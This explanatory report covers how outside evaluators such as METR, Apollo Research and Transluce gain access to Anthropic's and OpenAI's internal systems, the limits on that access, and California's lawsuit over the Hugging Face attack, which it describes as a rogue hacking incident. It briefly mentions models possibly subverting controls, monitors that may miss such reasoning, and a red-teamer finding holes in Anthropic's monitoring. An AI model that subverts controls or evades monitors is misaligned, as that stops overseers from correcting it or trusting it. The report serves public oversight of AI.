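In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined part of the August edition for METR, which also contains Anthropic's account of its review process before internal deployment. They called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the Risk Report, so they could judge whether the argument was coherent but could not compare it with the company's raw records. thezvi summarizes that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

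Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that, after its feedback, they made minor changes but kept all their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto can still distort the overall record, because the public sees only the reviews that a company allows, and reviewers who hope to be invited back may soften their criticism without being asked.

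METR had much more access for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

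METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

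If progress doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.6 times its earlier level. The estimate's range is also wide enough to include a modest speed-up. Readers can't easily settle the question themselves because, according to METR, some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk were redacted. Thezvi writes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

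Even this review came 113 days after the date it assessed. It may improve the next Risk Report, but a company that hands over new checkpoints every few weeks would have made several more handover decisions by then.

### Employee-level access at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are supposed to shorten that delay by working inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Apart from those restrictions, Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso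 de empleado* (2026).

Anthropic can't veto what this team publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may publicly dispute the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms are clearly better than the ones METR had agreed to for the October review before the announcement.

METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the weapons chapter of the August Risk Report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

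Before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. Critics also worry that the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. However, a bank cannot choose its regulator. Bank regulators can also order changes, whereas METR can advise the company and publish its findings but cannot order changes.

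### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. It also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi describes what each organisation will do:

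- Apollo Research will investigate whether training encouraged models to subvert controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. A second, broader assessment of the monitors is still under discussion.
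- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These are useful projects. Apollo's covers internal use directly, and METR can sample checkpoints and set its own priorities within the chosen run. But OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. As thezvi points out, none of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That job may be the most important one for handovers, because an evaluator could find a model well behaved without learning that the company had skipped the review.

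Limited access to employees is another problem. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with them. This may well discourage employees from reporting a skipped test.

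Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public already knows least about.

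Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack, accused the company of quietly walking back Altman's promise. He was one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired. Thezvi writes that the stated grounds involved inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, and worries that the firings will discourage others from speaking to assessors. That concern is reasonable whether or not the firings were justified, because an assessor who can't read Slack depends heavily on employees who are willing to talk.

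OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and have a process for getting statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and focused on the tools and models that matter most. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, should include information on how test results affect release decisions. That would be a step towards checking the decisions themselves, though OpenAI mentions only releases, not internal handovers.

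Outsiders have had little time to use either OpenAI's narrow assignments or Anthropic's broader access, so the difference between them is easy to exaggerate. Broad access has proved useful in a smaller exercise, however. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic's own staff had missed, despite having every opportunity to find them.

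### Could an outsider have stopped a handover?

When Anthropic gave its staff Mythos Preview on 24 February, California's SB 53 was already in force, but METR's embedded team did not exist yet. The law did not require Anthropic to get anyone's permission. The state could have sought a fine afterwards if Anthropic had broken its own framework, but a company that followed a permissive framework would not have risked one.

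Today that team might hear about a similar handover beforehand and warn Anthropic's leaders. The warning could be effective, because executives would know that if they ignored it, METR might later publish an account of what happened. But a 24-hour review would leave the team almost no time to run its own tests, and the company could go ahead despite its objections.

Before the Hugging Face attack, an outsider with no stake in OpenAI's research schedule might have taken the warning signs more seriously than the staff who let the work continue. METR's new assignment includes monitoring records for one large training run, so METR might never see similar trouble if it appeared in another run.

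The European Commission can require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the market or withdraw it. It is much less clear that this power covers a checkpoint that has never been on the market. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block internal deployment would close that gap, but none of the laws described here requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before a handover.

Courts can order a company to change its practices, but normally only after something has gone wrong. On 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its testing, and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI responded that the suit singled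 it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified.

Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only:

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. But the orders Bonta wants would probably matter more than the penalties. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he has asked a judge to make OpenAI change its business practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Engadget reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If the court agrees, OpenAI will have to meet those requirements before it runs its next dangerous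 test, regardless of its own framework.
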